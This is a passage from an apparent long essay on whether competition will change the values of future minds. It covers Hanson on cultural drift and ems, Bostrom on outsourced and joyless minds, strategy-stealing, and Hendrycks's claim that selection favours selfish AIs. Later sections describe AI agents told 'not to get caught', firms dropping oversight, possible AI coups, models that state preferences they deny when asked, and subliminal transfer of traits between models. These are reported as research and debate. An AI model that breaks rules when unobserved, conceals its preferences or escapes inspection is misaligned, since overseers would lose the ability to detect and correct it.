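Hanson uses the same fact about genes in *Long Views Are Competitive*, where he writes that each child shares only half our genes and so gets only half as much of our attention. But he predicts that our descendants will take much longer views than we do.

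Hanson's main argument appears in a 2018 post, *Long Views Are Coming*. Organisms, genes and cultures have always competed over the distant future, he says, but almost entirely through short-term behaviour, because planning far ahead is hard. Predators plan for part of a chase, farmers plan for a year, and modern organisations can make modest plans for a few years. If competition continues for long enough, he expects it to produce agents that care about the distant future and can plan for it effectively, and he expects those agents to come to dominate.

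Hanson would welcome this, because he thinks neglect of the long run is arguably the world's biggest problem. He wants people to speed it up by making planners more accountable. Someone who makes a fifty-year plan may have retired before anyone can tell whether it worked, whereas a failed five-year plan can end a career. If ordinary humans can't learn to take long views, he suggests freeing some organisations from close human control and letting them compete on how well they grow their assets. He admits he is hesitant about creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from ours.

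In response to this argument, Vallinder asks why long-term planning should keep getting easier. Chimpanzees and ravens can plan their tool use hours ahead, which fits Hanson's trend, but that trend is still based on very few examples. Vallinder also asks whether caring explicitly about the distant future would be enough of an advantage. He cites a 2022 study by Uwe Sunde and colleagues, which found that more patient populations have higher incomes and more physical and human capital, and infers that taking a long view may help in at least some environments.

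That evidence is suggestive, but wealth may also make people patient, since it is easier to wait when basic needs are secure. And many rich countries with patient populations now have birth rates below replacement, so patience about money doesn't guarantee descendants. According to Vallinder, Hanson also predicts that future beings will come to directly value having many descendants, because those who plan for it will have more. Even if both predictions are right, two agents could care equally about the next million years but want very different futures. Vallinder notes that not all ways of caring about the future are equally good.

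### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson's prediction about long views depends on continued competition, but he now believes that competition between whole cultures has nearly stopped. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that humanity has broken the process that made it successful. He calls the result cultural drift, which includes predictable changes, such as the return to forager habits, as well as random ones.

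In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson compares each culture to a point that must stay within a moving region where cultures thrive. Cultures are more likely to keep up if there are many of them, those outside the region fail quickly, the region moves slowly, and the cultures themselves don't wander much.

Hanson says all four conditions were good in 1700. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with about a thousand people. War, famine and disease soon destroyed those with harmful customs. The economy doubled roughly every thousand years, and people tried to live as their parents had. Since then, governments have merged the peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones, and the world's elites have come to share a single culture. Cultures now rarely die, and the economy doubles in less than twenty years. Youth movements change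 customs on purpose, usually for reasons unrelated to whether the new ones will help a society last.

In the random walk with a pull, for example, if the steps became twice as long and the pull fell to a tenth of its strength, the typical distance from the optimum would eventually rise from about 7 of the original steps to about 45.

Hanson is worried about norms that people can't easily vary on their own. One of his examples is the sale of organs, which only Iran allows, so other countries learn little about whether it works. He isn't worried about technology or business methods, because firms can still try different ones and fail.

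His main example is falling birth rates, which he attributes to about half a dozen cultural trends. Nettle describes a mechanism that could drive some of these trends. If people have to choose between a prestigious career and a large family, the prestigious people whom others copy will tend to have few children. Small families will then spread by imitation, even though genes for wanting a small family would tend to die out.

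Hanson expects the world's population and economy to shrink and innovation to stop. He thinks other societies became liberal largely to keep up with successful liberal ones, so he expects liberal attitudes to fade too. Eventually, he expects insular religious groups that double every twenty years, such as the Amish and Haredi Jews, to take over, as the Christians did in Rome. The Amish now number about 400,000 and, at that rate, would reach eight billion in a little under 290 years.

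However, few groups keep growing like that for three centuries. Vallinder cites a later assessment that found growth may be slowing in some high-fertility religious groups. If the Amish took forty years to double instead of twenty, they would need more than 570 years. They might also change as they grew, with liberal offshoots becoming the majority. Hanson himself expects the winners to grow rich, form a monoculture of their own and decline in turn.

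*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a post that followed the interview, calls the prediction about innovation the weakest part of the argument. Hanson relies on models by the economist Charles Jones, who says his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, think that schools and research institutions have made innovation depend less on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going but doubts it will arrive in time. The post considers this doubt too pessimistic.

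The loss of variety may also be less complete than Hanson believes. National values have diverged in the World Values Survey, which is evidence against his view, though elites could have converged while their publics diverged. Selection can also remove a practice without the culture dying. Legal slavery, for example, disappeared from many countries whose people and languages survived. Hanson can reply that people now copy whatever has high status, and that a practice's status doesn't indicate whether it will last.

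*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post, asks from whose point of view this is a problem. If the Amish replace a culture that has too few children, the post argues, cultural evolution is working normally. Hanson replied that people would lose things they value about their culture, and that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to stop the Christians from replacing it. He told Ivan that the Amish and Haredim are good people who keep their promises and help their neighbours, but that they don't share what he values most, which is open intellectual inquiry. He would consider their victory a serious loss, though he has said it would be "not that terrible" because humanity would survive. Even by Hanson's own values, then, these successors would be different but not alien in the strict sense.

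## Would competition favour successors whose lives we would not value?

If the Amish inherited the world, they would still sing hymns, fall in love and enjoy their dinners. Bostrom describes two ways competition might produce successors who do none of these things.

### Minds that outsource themselves

In one scenario, some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as its arithmetic or language abilities, and connect them with parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and spread. Uploads soon have little reason to keep their own arithmetic when they can rent a better module to do their accounts. They can also hire a language module to put their thoughts into words and, eventually, an executive module to read their goals and manage their lives. Some uploads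 prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient, so the others gradually outcompete them.

Every step is a sensible purchase, much as every step except the last was good for the clay in Cairns-Smith's theory. The result could be an economy of modules and vast assemblies of them, many cleverer than anything alive today, in which nothing is conscious. Bostrom says this would be, in a sense, "an uninhabited society". He thinks such a world would be worthless because nobody would be there to benefit from its wealth. He does not object to minds made of silicon.

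The scenario assumes that minds can be divided into modules that are useful separately. But an arithmetic module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and both only with a matching executive module. The most efficient bundle of abilities could then be about as complex as a human mind. Bostrom grants this, but he points out that human minds evolved under limits that uploads would escape. Nobody can copy neurons at will or plug them into another person's head. Once minds can copy and share their parts this way, minds like ours may no longer have a niche.

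### Minds that only work

In the other scenario, everyone stays conscious but has nothing to enjoy. Humans like jokes, games, music and company because a taste for such things once helped their ancestors leave descendants, but that taste might not help in future. The fittest worker could be one who works without pause at something dull, such as improving the eighth decimal place of a measure of output, and wants nothing else.

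This world contains experience, so it isn't worthless like the uninhabited one, but Bostrom considers it radically impoverished. Most people would probably rate it very low. Someone who thinks hard work is noble in itself might rate it higher, though even that person would usually want the work to serve some purpose.

### Why leisure might not last

People today have more free time and comfort than these scenarios would allow, but Bostrom thinks this may be a passing phase. Humans want many things other than descendants, and they reproduce slowly. A couple can have at most about one child a year, and each child takes a long time to mature. For both reasons, the world economy has long grown faster than the population, and average income has risen. Malthus expected population growth to keep wages down, and so far he looks wrong.

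Uploads would escape the biological limit on how fast a population can grow, because a copy is an adult from the start. If one upload copied itself every day and each copy did the same, there would be more than eight billion of them in 33 days. A government that guaranteed them all an income would go bankrupt however fast its economy grew. Expanding into space wouldn't help for long, because even settlers moving at the speed of light would gain territory only in proportion to the cube of the time elapsed, and steady doubling eventually outpaces that. Unless something limits copying, average income falls until few uploads can afford another copy.

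Art and play might still survive. Our ancestors danced and joked in the Pleistocene, when life was hard, and one explanation is that these activities advertise qualities that are difficult to fake, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts that the need to advertise would preserve them. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need to do because they would reproduce by copying. Uploads may also have better ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already trust bank statements more than designer suits, and an upload might let an auditor inspect its mind directly. Some costly displays are also not worth having, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs on the north-west coast of America publicly destroyed huge amounts of their own wealth.

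### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom calls minds that stay conscious and keep their hobbies "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. Their rivals could outcompete them in two senses. The rivals could take their resources until no eudaemonic agents were left, as usually happens when one species displaces another. Or the eudaemonic agents could survive for ever, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but own a shrinking share of all resources.

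Suppose eudaemonic agents begin with 90% of the world's wealth, which grows by 2% a year, while their rivals' wealth grows by 3%. If everybody respects property, the eudaemonic agents will be about 20,000 times richer after 500 years, but their share of the world's wealth will have fallen to about 6%.

Bostrom thinks this would still be a disaster, because the rivals would have used up matter and sunlight that could have supported worthwhile lives. Somebody who wants as much flourishing as possible will agree with him, but somebody who mainly wants humanity and its pleasures to continue somewhere could be content with 6%, as long as it was safe. Bostrom doubts it would be, because rivals with most of the power might stop respecting property.

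### The case for a singleton

If evolution is heading towards one of these outcomes, eudaemonic agents might try to stop their rivals from arising. Error-correcting copies could prevent accidental mutations, but new kinds of mind can also come from learning, growing up, a persuasive idea or an unexpected combination of modules. Preventing all of these would require forbidding nearly every experiment. It would probably be too late anyway, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves thousands of times and give up leisure if it helped them spread, and Bostrom sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical.

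So he turns to changing which agents are fit. Laws and customs already affect who prospers. A society could tax outsourcing and subsidise whole, conscious minds, which would cost less than a ban because outsourcing would continue where it was most productive. It wouldn't have to favour eudaemonic agents everywhere. Robots that feel nothing might be very useful to them, as long as eudaemonic agents still did best in some niches.

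Without a tax, people who value such minds may not pay for them. Bostrom argues that their values may change, and that more productive rivals may steal from them, openly or by lobbying. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people may all want flourishing minds to exist in the distant future, but each spends her money on something else because she can see that her own contribution would make almost no difference.

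The tax must also cover everybody. A country that taxes its most productive minds grows more slowly than a neighbour that doesn't, so selection among countries undoes the tax's effect at home. A government that foresees this may drop the tax long before its country is overtaken. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, with no outside competitors, could control evolution permanently. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a permanent alliance or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code.

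Hanson mostly accepts this reasoning but draws the opposite practical conclusion. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he writes that the only way out he can see is to stop evolution, or slow it greatly, under a strong government of the whole civilisation. He thinks that such a civilisation would risk slowly rotting, and that escape isn't worth that risk. He also says that selection continues under any government. If a government decides who may reproduce, descendants will be good at winning its favour. This poses a difficulty for Bostrom's subsidies, because officials can reward only signs of flourishing, and selection would then favour minds that showed those signs using as few resources as possible.

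Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. His argument also gives more support to the conclusion that a community would lose share than that it would die out. An isolated community that could defend itself with few resources might tax whatever it liked and still survive, even as it became a tiny part of the whole.

### Which settlers win a race to the stars?

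*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) considers competition among space settlers, which is easier to analyse because distance keeps any authority from controlling it. Settlers send "seeds", or self-sufficient probes, to stars or other concentrations of resources. Each seed that arrives builds up an economy and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first to arrive gets it. If settlers start with varied values, can act on them, and continue for many generations, as Hanson assumes, the only lineages left at the front are those that move as fast as they can without dying out.

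As a result, only one seed from each star survives, on average, to settle another. Suppose a star launches 1,000 seeds and two of them succeed. The lineage can then send its seeds faster, lose one of those two and still replace itself. Some lineage will do this and pull ahead, and speeds will keep rising until just one seed in a thousand survives. Settlers at the front also become infinitely patient about any investment whose returns keep up with the wave.

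Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, describes frontier settlers who spend little on luxuries and neglect what happens to a star after their seeds have left. He compares them with wild animals and with people who lived at subsistence level, but adds that they could still find value, nobility and happiness in their lives. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

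Hanson's account is less bleak behind the front, where most of the settled territory will eventually be. If settlers put every resource into the race, they would leave wreckage and abandoned colonies. But a lineage can stay competitive while occasionally leaving a few members behind, and these could fill the surrounding region. Hanson thinks that conquering a settled star would take far more resources than defending one, and that selection against staying behind is weak. The character of these settlers would then depend largely on what their fast-moving ancestors happened to pass on.

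How much selection changes values depends heavily on the number of generations. *Space races*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short hops, where selection acts over many generations, with a model in which each probe travels a very long way. Settling by long jumps takes few generations, so the values of those who launch the first probes are more likely to last.

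### *The Age of Em*

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson also predicted what competition would do to uploads themselves, which he calls "ems", short for brain emulations. In his scenario, ems compete freely, copies are cheap, and wages fall close to the cost of running a mind, as Bostrom feared. The economy doubles every month or so, and ems work most of the time. Most are copies of fewer than a thousand people, chosen because they are exceptionally productive, and copies of the same person form clans whose members trust one another.

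These workers are recognisably human. They have friends and lovers, gossip at work, and spend their time off in attractive virtual places, since simulating scenery takes little computing power compared with running a mind. They never go hungry or fall ill. Hanson expects them to be more religious than people in rich countries today and more accepting of hierarchy and long hours, which in his terms makes them more like farmers than foragers. He also expects most of them to be fairly content, because highly productive people usually are.

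Hanson's scenario differs from Bostrom's outsourcers mainly in one technical assumption, that engineers can copy a brain without understanding it well enough to take it apart. They can make small adjustments but can't extract an ability such as arithmetic and sell it separately. Competition can therefore select only among whole human minds, and love and humour survive as parts of those minds. If engineers later learned to separate the parts, Bostrom's scenario could begin. Hanson limits his forecast to an era that may last only a year or two for humans, though it would feel like thousands of years to an em running a thousand times faster.

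Copying also makes it harder to judge such a world by asking its inhabitants. Suppose an em plumber takes a day off and then splits into 1,000 copies, each of which works for a day. Afterwards 999 copies end and one goes on to the next day off. The one who continues remembers a life that was half leisure, though about 99.9% of all days lived were spent working.

By the three tests, ems' values would differ from ours but be easy to understand, and people would disagree about how to rate them. Someone who cares about variety and freedom may find trillions of contented workaholics dismal, but most people would see a difference between them and an empty planet.

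### Can other values use the winning strategy?

The strongest replies to Bostrom deny that ruthless values have any real advantage. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run future, made this case in 2012 by imagining two civilisations that start settling space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts took nearly everything, almost all the potential value would be lost, but an even split could be half as good as the Eudaimonians taking everything.

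Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would spread almost exactly as fast as the Locusts. They could expand just as the Locusts do until they reached the most distant galaxies, and only then turn their resources to happy lives. Their probes would need some extra instructions, but any probe must already carry star maps, industrial designs and an artificial intelligence to run everything, so the additions might slow it by one part in a trillion. After a journey of ten billion light years, a Eudaimonian probe would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days late. Chance differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

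The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, so only those within a few billion light years are reachable. Because the race to settle them has an end, a tiny handicap need not be decisive, as it would be in an endless race. Shulman uses the same limit to argue against the fear that settlers would burn most of what they find. The Eudaimonians would burn resources for speed as long as they gained more than they burned, but they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies, because there would be no others left to reach.

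Hanson accepted this, provided that the patient side controlled a large part of the initial frontier and raced as aggressively as everyone else, which he said would require a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person who has it.

The reply depends on how much caring about the destination would slow the probes. If it slowed them by one part in a million, they would arrive about 10,000 years late. If it slowed them by 1%, they would arrive 100 million years late, after every contested galaxy had been taken.

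The AI researcher Paul Christiano generalised the point beyond space in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). Anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive, gather resources and resist being pushed aside, whatever they ultimately want to do with it. Someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy people will first gather resources as eagerly as a rival does, so that the rival doesn't take over, and use them to make people happy later. The idea is now called strategy-stealing, after Christiano's later post *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019).

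Christiano admits that history doesn't look like this. Animals rarely choose actions by working back from a distant goal, so they had to evolve other drives that led to expansion. Parents also can't make children who share their values exactly, and even a charitable foundation drifts towards the outlook of the people it can hire. If future agents can plan well and can choose what their successors value, Christiano expects selection to favour patience instead of selfishness, because the most influential agents in a thousand years will be those whose predecessors cared what would happen then.

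Christiano, like Hanson, predicts long views, but he is more optimistic about what people who take them will want. He thinks that people's desires, apart from what they want for themselves in the near future, are close to their stated moral beliefs. He guesses that a world shaped by everyone's long-term wishes would be worse than one shaped by his own, perhaps by a factor of ten but probably not by a factor of a thousand. He suspects that altruists would create most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of resources, because nobody else would be trying to create it.

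Christiano offers little evidence for this part of his argument, though much of his optimism depends on it. The people with the longest plans have included founders of dynasties and religions as well as altruists. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a paper that examines his argument premise by premise, doubts that people with our values would gain outsized influence, or that they would use it well. It concludes that we have no principled way to put a precise probability on the future being good.

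### What does it cost to hold a value?

Shulman and Christiano can be right only if, once agents can plan, holding a value puts them at almost no competitive disadvantage. If so, competition will select for skill and patience, and the winners will keep whatever values they started with. If some values do put agents at a disadvantage, competition will continue to gradually eliminate those values, however intelligent everyone becomes.

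A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum calls the first possibility "decoupling" and argues that many people are too confident of it. The writer accepts that planners can postpone what they want, but only if they can make sure that their later selves and successors will still want it. Checking this takes effort, and an agent that is content for any successor to gain power can skip the checks, try bolder designs and spread copies of itself more freely. Empires have often lost control of colonies that later became powerful, but those colonies still gave them far more influence than staying at home would have.

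The effect depends on how much the checks slow growth and how often agents must repeat them. Suppose careful and careless agents each begin with half of all resources, and checking reduces the careful agents' growth by a fixed percentage every time they design a new generation of successors. The table gives the careful agents' share of resources afterwards.

| Cost of care per generation | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
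|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49.8% | 47.5% | 27% |
| 1% | 47.5% | 27% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 37% | 0.6% | practically nothing |

Shulman's case is even safer than the top left corner of the table, because the competitive disadvantage is tiny and the race ends. The forum writer expects something closer to the lower right, at least during a period of rapid redesign, when each generation of minds differs so much from the last that its values are hard to verify. Nobody has measured the disadvantage. The writer gives continued competition over values a probability of at least 30%. But an agent that doesn't care what its successors want will also have fewer descendants like itself, so the writer expects selection to favour a middling degree of stability.

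Continued competition would also make some of the worst outcomes less likely, since it would weed out fanatics who want to make one goal permanent. The forum writer compares the likely winners to an unknown alien species and guesses that a future they controlled would be about 10% as good as one humans controlled.

Checking successors isn't the only possible competitive disadvantage. In a 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith distinguishes wasteful races from competition in which some values are themselves a handicap. If two sides build huge arsenals that neither wants, both gain from an agreement to stop. No such agreement is possible with locusts, who enjoy burning resources and might strip a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. He lists other handicaps. Someone who refuses to lie or steal can't copy a strategy that depends on doing so. Someone who wants to protect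 frail biological humans gives an enemy something to threaten. Those who stop to reflect on what is good may lose to those who don't.

A commenter on the talk thinks Carlsmith is too pessimistic about locusts. The commenter thinks there is a roughly 80% chance that defence beats attack in space, and so expects that leaving locusts alone would lose only about a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith has often heard such confidence about space warfare and finds it surprising.

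These handicaps affect some values much more than others. Someone who wants there to be happy people in the year ten billion can postpone everything until the race is over, so Shulman's argument works well for her values. Bostrom's hobbyists want to dance and see their friends now, and they can't put that off without giving up the life they were trying to protect. They could own efficient machines that compete for them, but they can't reinvest the resources they use for dancing. If the race never ends, patient altruists will behave exactly like locusts, because they will go on postponing what they value for ever.

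Hanson predicts that future beings will directly value having descendants, which suggests that even successful postponement wouldn't last. He argues in *On Evolved Values* that a simple, explicit goal works in more environments than humans' muddle of desires. But Shulman's Eudaimonians also have an explicit goal, and as long as the competition continues, it leads them to act just as they would if they directly valued descendants. Hanson therefore needs some further disadvantage, such as the effort of remembering what they are competing for.

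The history of life can support either side. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in his *Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), argues that human values arose from ruthless competition for limited resources, so competition can't work only against what we value. He has since said that it can produce goodness but doesn't always. A reader replied that it produced kindness among humans of similar power, which gives a weak predecessor little reason to expect kindness from a strong successor.

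Consciousness is the most important case, because Bostrom's uninhabited society is possible only if minds can work without it. Carlsmith suggests that any agent able to model itself and reflect on its own thinking might be conscious to some degree. Locusts have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be such agents and might therefore be conscious. But if consciousness uses resources without helping an agent compete, competition would tend to remove it, even if it made the agent's life better. Nobody yet knows what consciousness does for a mind or what resources it requires.

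## Would machine successors be stranger than human descendants?

Competition can only act on the values that successors already have, and a machine need not start with the same values as a human child. Many people therefore fear machine successors more than human ones, but Hanson thinks our human descendants will be stranger than we expect and our machines more familiar.

### Hanson's case

He made the argument about humans in 2018. Human values change mostly as new people replace old ones, and the change looks to him like a random walk with no obvious limit. He therefore asks why new AIs with new values should worry us more than new humans with new values. Genetic engineering will widen the range of values humans can have, and editing uploaded brains could widen it further. He grants that an AI system could in principle have any values at all, but in the shorter run he expects such systems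 to work alongside people, in jobs that people once did.

Machines might also make values change faster, but Hanson thinks this matters less than it seems to. People who care less about the remote future can measure remoteness in years or by how much has changed. He thinks they should measure it by change, in which case a century's worth of drift in a decade is no worse for them than the same drift over a century.

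He made the argument about machines in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). There he uses "genes" for whatever parts of a person shape how she and her descendants behave, and says that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been cultural. Developers want AI systems that can share our world, so they are giving them tendencies to express and value such things as awe, laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty. When these systems help to build better ones, they will tend to pass the same things on. Hanson concludes that AIs are literally our descendants, which makes succession by construction a kind of succession by descent. (Whether that gives us a reason to favour them is a separate question.)

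However, a system can express a value without holding it, just as a receptionist can learn to sound delighted by every caller. A system that has learned from everything people have written about friendship could say the right things about it whether or not it would ever choose to bring a friendship about. Hanson's argument depends on machines holding the values they express, but developers mostly see only what the machines express.

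### What biology holds in place

Garfinkel thinks that human biology strongly biases people towards certain values, even if it doesn't strictly limit them, and that AI systems need not share those biases. Anyone worried about future agents with very different and bad values therefore has good reason to focus on AI. He thinks the change AI brings could turn out much worse by our values than farming did by the values of foragers. He treats this as separate from whether we will have less freedom than earlier generations to choose the outcome.

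In the random walks described earlier, a population with no pull back toward its starting point ended up about three times as far from it after 480 generations as one with a 1% pull. If biology supplies such a pull for humans and nothing does for machines, machine values will drift that much further. Machines could also pass through those generations sooner. Developers who replaced their models twice a year would reach 480 generations in 240 years, and systems that redesigned themselves daily would reach that number in sixteen months.

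But customers, laws and training on human writing could all draw machines' values back towards ours, at least while humans are the customers and make the laws. Hanson also doesn't accept that human nature holds people's values so firmly in place. One reader compared human nature to a tether, and said that AI systems lack one because the next software update can change their values. Hanson replied that he was questioning how plastic humans are compared with AIs. The historical record gives Garfinkel some support, because although values have changed a great deal in the 12,000 years since foraging, a forager would still recognise most of them.

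Each generation so far has been almost the same genetically as the one before, which Grace calls a safety net, but she points out that this may not last. Even if parents could design their children to share their values, values would still drift, because some parents would have more children than others. Parents might also want their children to differ from them. A couple might decide that their daughter could do without their own weakness for fudge and would benefit from a stronger work ethic. If most parents made choices like this, values could change very fast.

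She thinks uploads offer perhaps the best chance of human values surviving far into an age of machines, because they would start as close copies of human minds. But she doesn't expect this to last, because employers would have the means and the motive to alter uploads to make them more useful, and many of these alterations would change what the uploads want.

The answer depends on which human descendants we compare the machines with. Garfinkel's point is strong if those descendants have unaltered brains and bodies. But many generations of genetic design or brain editing would make them much more like machines, and Hanson may then be right that the difference hardly matters.

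### The premise that Carlsmith rejects

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs Hanson's position as an argument in three steps.

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless.
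2. In fact, neither of these things is true.
3. The greater fear is therefore an arbitrary preference for one's own group, which Hanson calls "othering" the AIs.

Carlsmith rejects the second step. Hanson supports it by saying that AIs will be more like us than people expect, but Carlsmith finds this claim "under-argued" in two places. First, developers will train AIs to fit into the human economy, but this doesn't show that the AIs will have values like ours. Second, Hanson relies on laws and social pressure to restrain AIs, as they restrain people, but these may stop working if AIs hold most of the hard power. Carlsmith adds that Hanson doesn't tend to say how alien would be too alien. Hanson seems to expect a varied world that keeps some legacies of the present, but we might not care about those legacies.

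Hanson also supports the second step by arguing that future humans will differ from us more than people expect. Carlsmith takes this argument more seriously. He suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified ancient Greeks or foragers would be by our values if they thought them over. But he accepts that if human values would drift until our descendants' world was worthless to us, we would face much the same problem without AI.

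A commenter thinks Carlsmith has missed part of Hanson's case, that AIs won't necessarily unite against humans. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't think of themselves as a group with shared interests. An AI planning a coup would have to tell other AIs, any of which might disagree and expose it. Another commenter replies that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably on our side. The argument also applies only to the danger of violence, since a thousand rival AIs might never manage a coup and still each want something we would consider worthless.

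### Wild animals or livestock?

If training and human company don't determine what machines will value, selection among machines might. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between countries weakens efforts to make AI safe. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, meaning that they will pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. He expects them to outcompete any kinder systems that some developers build.

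Hendrycks tells a story, which he calls speculative, to show how this might happen. One company instructs its AI agents never to break the law, and a less scrupulous company instructs its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they earn more, and other companies copy them. After months without trouble, companies save money by no longer checking what their agents do. Eventually AIs design the next AIs, and those least bound by their original programmers improve fastest and drift furthest. Hendrycks notes that millions of AI generations could pass in one human lifetime.

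In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's three conditions are only a minimum. Using a framework from Godfrey-Smith, they argue that a process can meet all three and still be unlike evolution in the wild. In the standard biological case, offspring inherit only from their parents and differ from them by small, unplanned changes. AI developers borrow ideas from their rivals, which mixes the lines of descent, and often replace a whole design at once. They also have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. Boudry and Friederich therefore class AI development as domestication, and they conclude that even ruthless market competition need not favour selfish machines. They agree with Hendrycks only about very intelligent AIs that went feral and competed without human supervision.

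Both arguments can be right, under different conditions. Boudry and Friederich are right if people control which systems get copied, can detect unwanted traits, and will reject systems that have them even when those systems earn more. Hendrycks is right if AIs control their own copying, or if people control it but select for results without seeing how a system achieved them.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on detection. Suppose 10% of AI agents break the law whenever it benefits them, and this gives them 5% more copies per generation than the rest. Without inspection, they will be half the population after 45 generations. If inspectors catch and delete 10% of the lawbreakers in each generation, the ratio of lawbreakers to the rest will instead halve about every 12 generations. Inspectors only have to catch about one lawbreaker in 21 in each generation to stop them from spreading.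 But the surviving lawbreakers will tend to be the hardest to catch, so the inspectors' success rate may fall just when they think the problem is under control.

Domestication is also less reassuring than it sounds, because breeders get the traits they want, which other people may not want. People bred gamecocks to fight. A company with complete control over its AI systems could likewise train them to be ruthless towards everyone outside the company.

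But an AI that is selfish in Hendrycks's sense doesn't have to be alien in the strict sense, because "selfish" describes how it treats us. A selfish AI might take everything we own and fill the world with music. That would be a catastrophe for us, but we might not consider the resulting world worthless.

Hanson expects strong selection among machines. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that unless regulation prevents it, wages would fall to subsistence for all digital minds, as they do for his ems, and badly adapted minds could die of poverty as our ancestors did. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he sees hope in this kind of pressure. People resist letting capitalism control more of human life but seem more willing to let it control the world of AIs, where it could make selection strong enough to end the cultural drift that worries him.

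This is hard to reconcile with his forecast that AIs will pass on laughter, friendship and liberty. Selection strong enough to correct cultural drift would also be strong enough to remove any of these that put their bearers at a disadvantage. Knowing what machines inherit from humans may therefore help a good deal in predicting the values of the first few generations, but much less by the hundredth.

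### Do language models have preferences of their own?

Current language models offer some evidence about those first generations. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions, in both orders, and asked which event each model would prefer.

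They tried to fit each model's answers with a single scale of utility, a number for how much the model prefers each outcome. Because models don't always give the same answer, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility varies. The predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If x averages one point more than y and both variances are 1, the model should pick x about 76% of the time. The model's preferences are consistent when one set of averages and variances predicts answers that the researchers didn't use to fit it.

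Larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of sets of three options, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

The larger the models were, the more their rankings agreed, even when different companies had made them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this happens because the models learn from much the same text. If so, Hanson has some support, because human writing would be making the values of different machines more alike. But the models' shared values may still differ from ours. From GPT-4o's choices, the researchers calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that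 it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Few people would endorse either ranking, and presumably no developer intended them. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and found that a single ranking for each subject predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. But it also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour, so a model can state a preference consistently without being motivated by it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several hidden rankings predict a model's choices better than one does. If that is right, a model may not have one set of values for a successor to inherit.

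Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numbers instead of choices, such as how much a person would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. This doesn't contradict the finding about rankings, because a model can rank three hotels the same way every time and still give inconsistent prices for them. The models were also judging what a user wants, so their answers reveal less about any preferences the models may have themselves.

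All these experiments ask about fairly ordinary outcomes, so even close agreement between a model and people would not answer the fragility argument.

### What one model inherits from another

Models already help make other models. Developers commonly train one model on a capable model's output to pass on useful behaviour, as Tang, Anand and Paulo note in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). Other traits could pass in the same way without anyone intending it.

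Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained on another model's text can pick up a trait from it even when the text has nothing to do with that trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, and train a "student" model on the rest. When they then ask the student to name its favourite animal, it sometimes says that it loves cats, although it was never shown the instruction or any mention of a cat.

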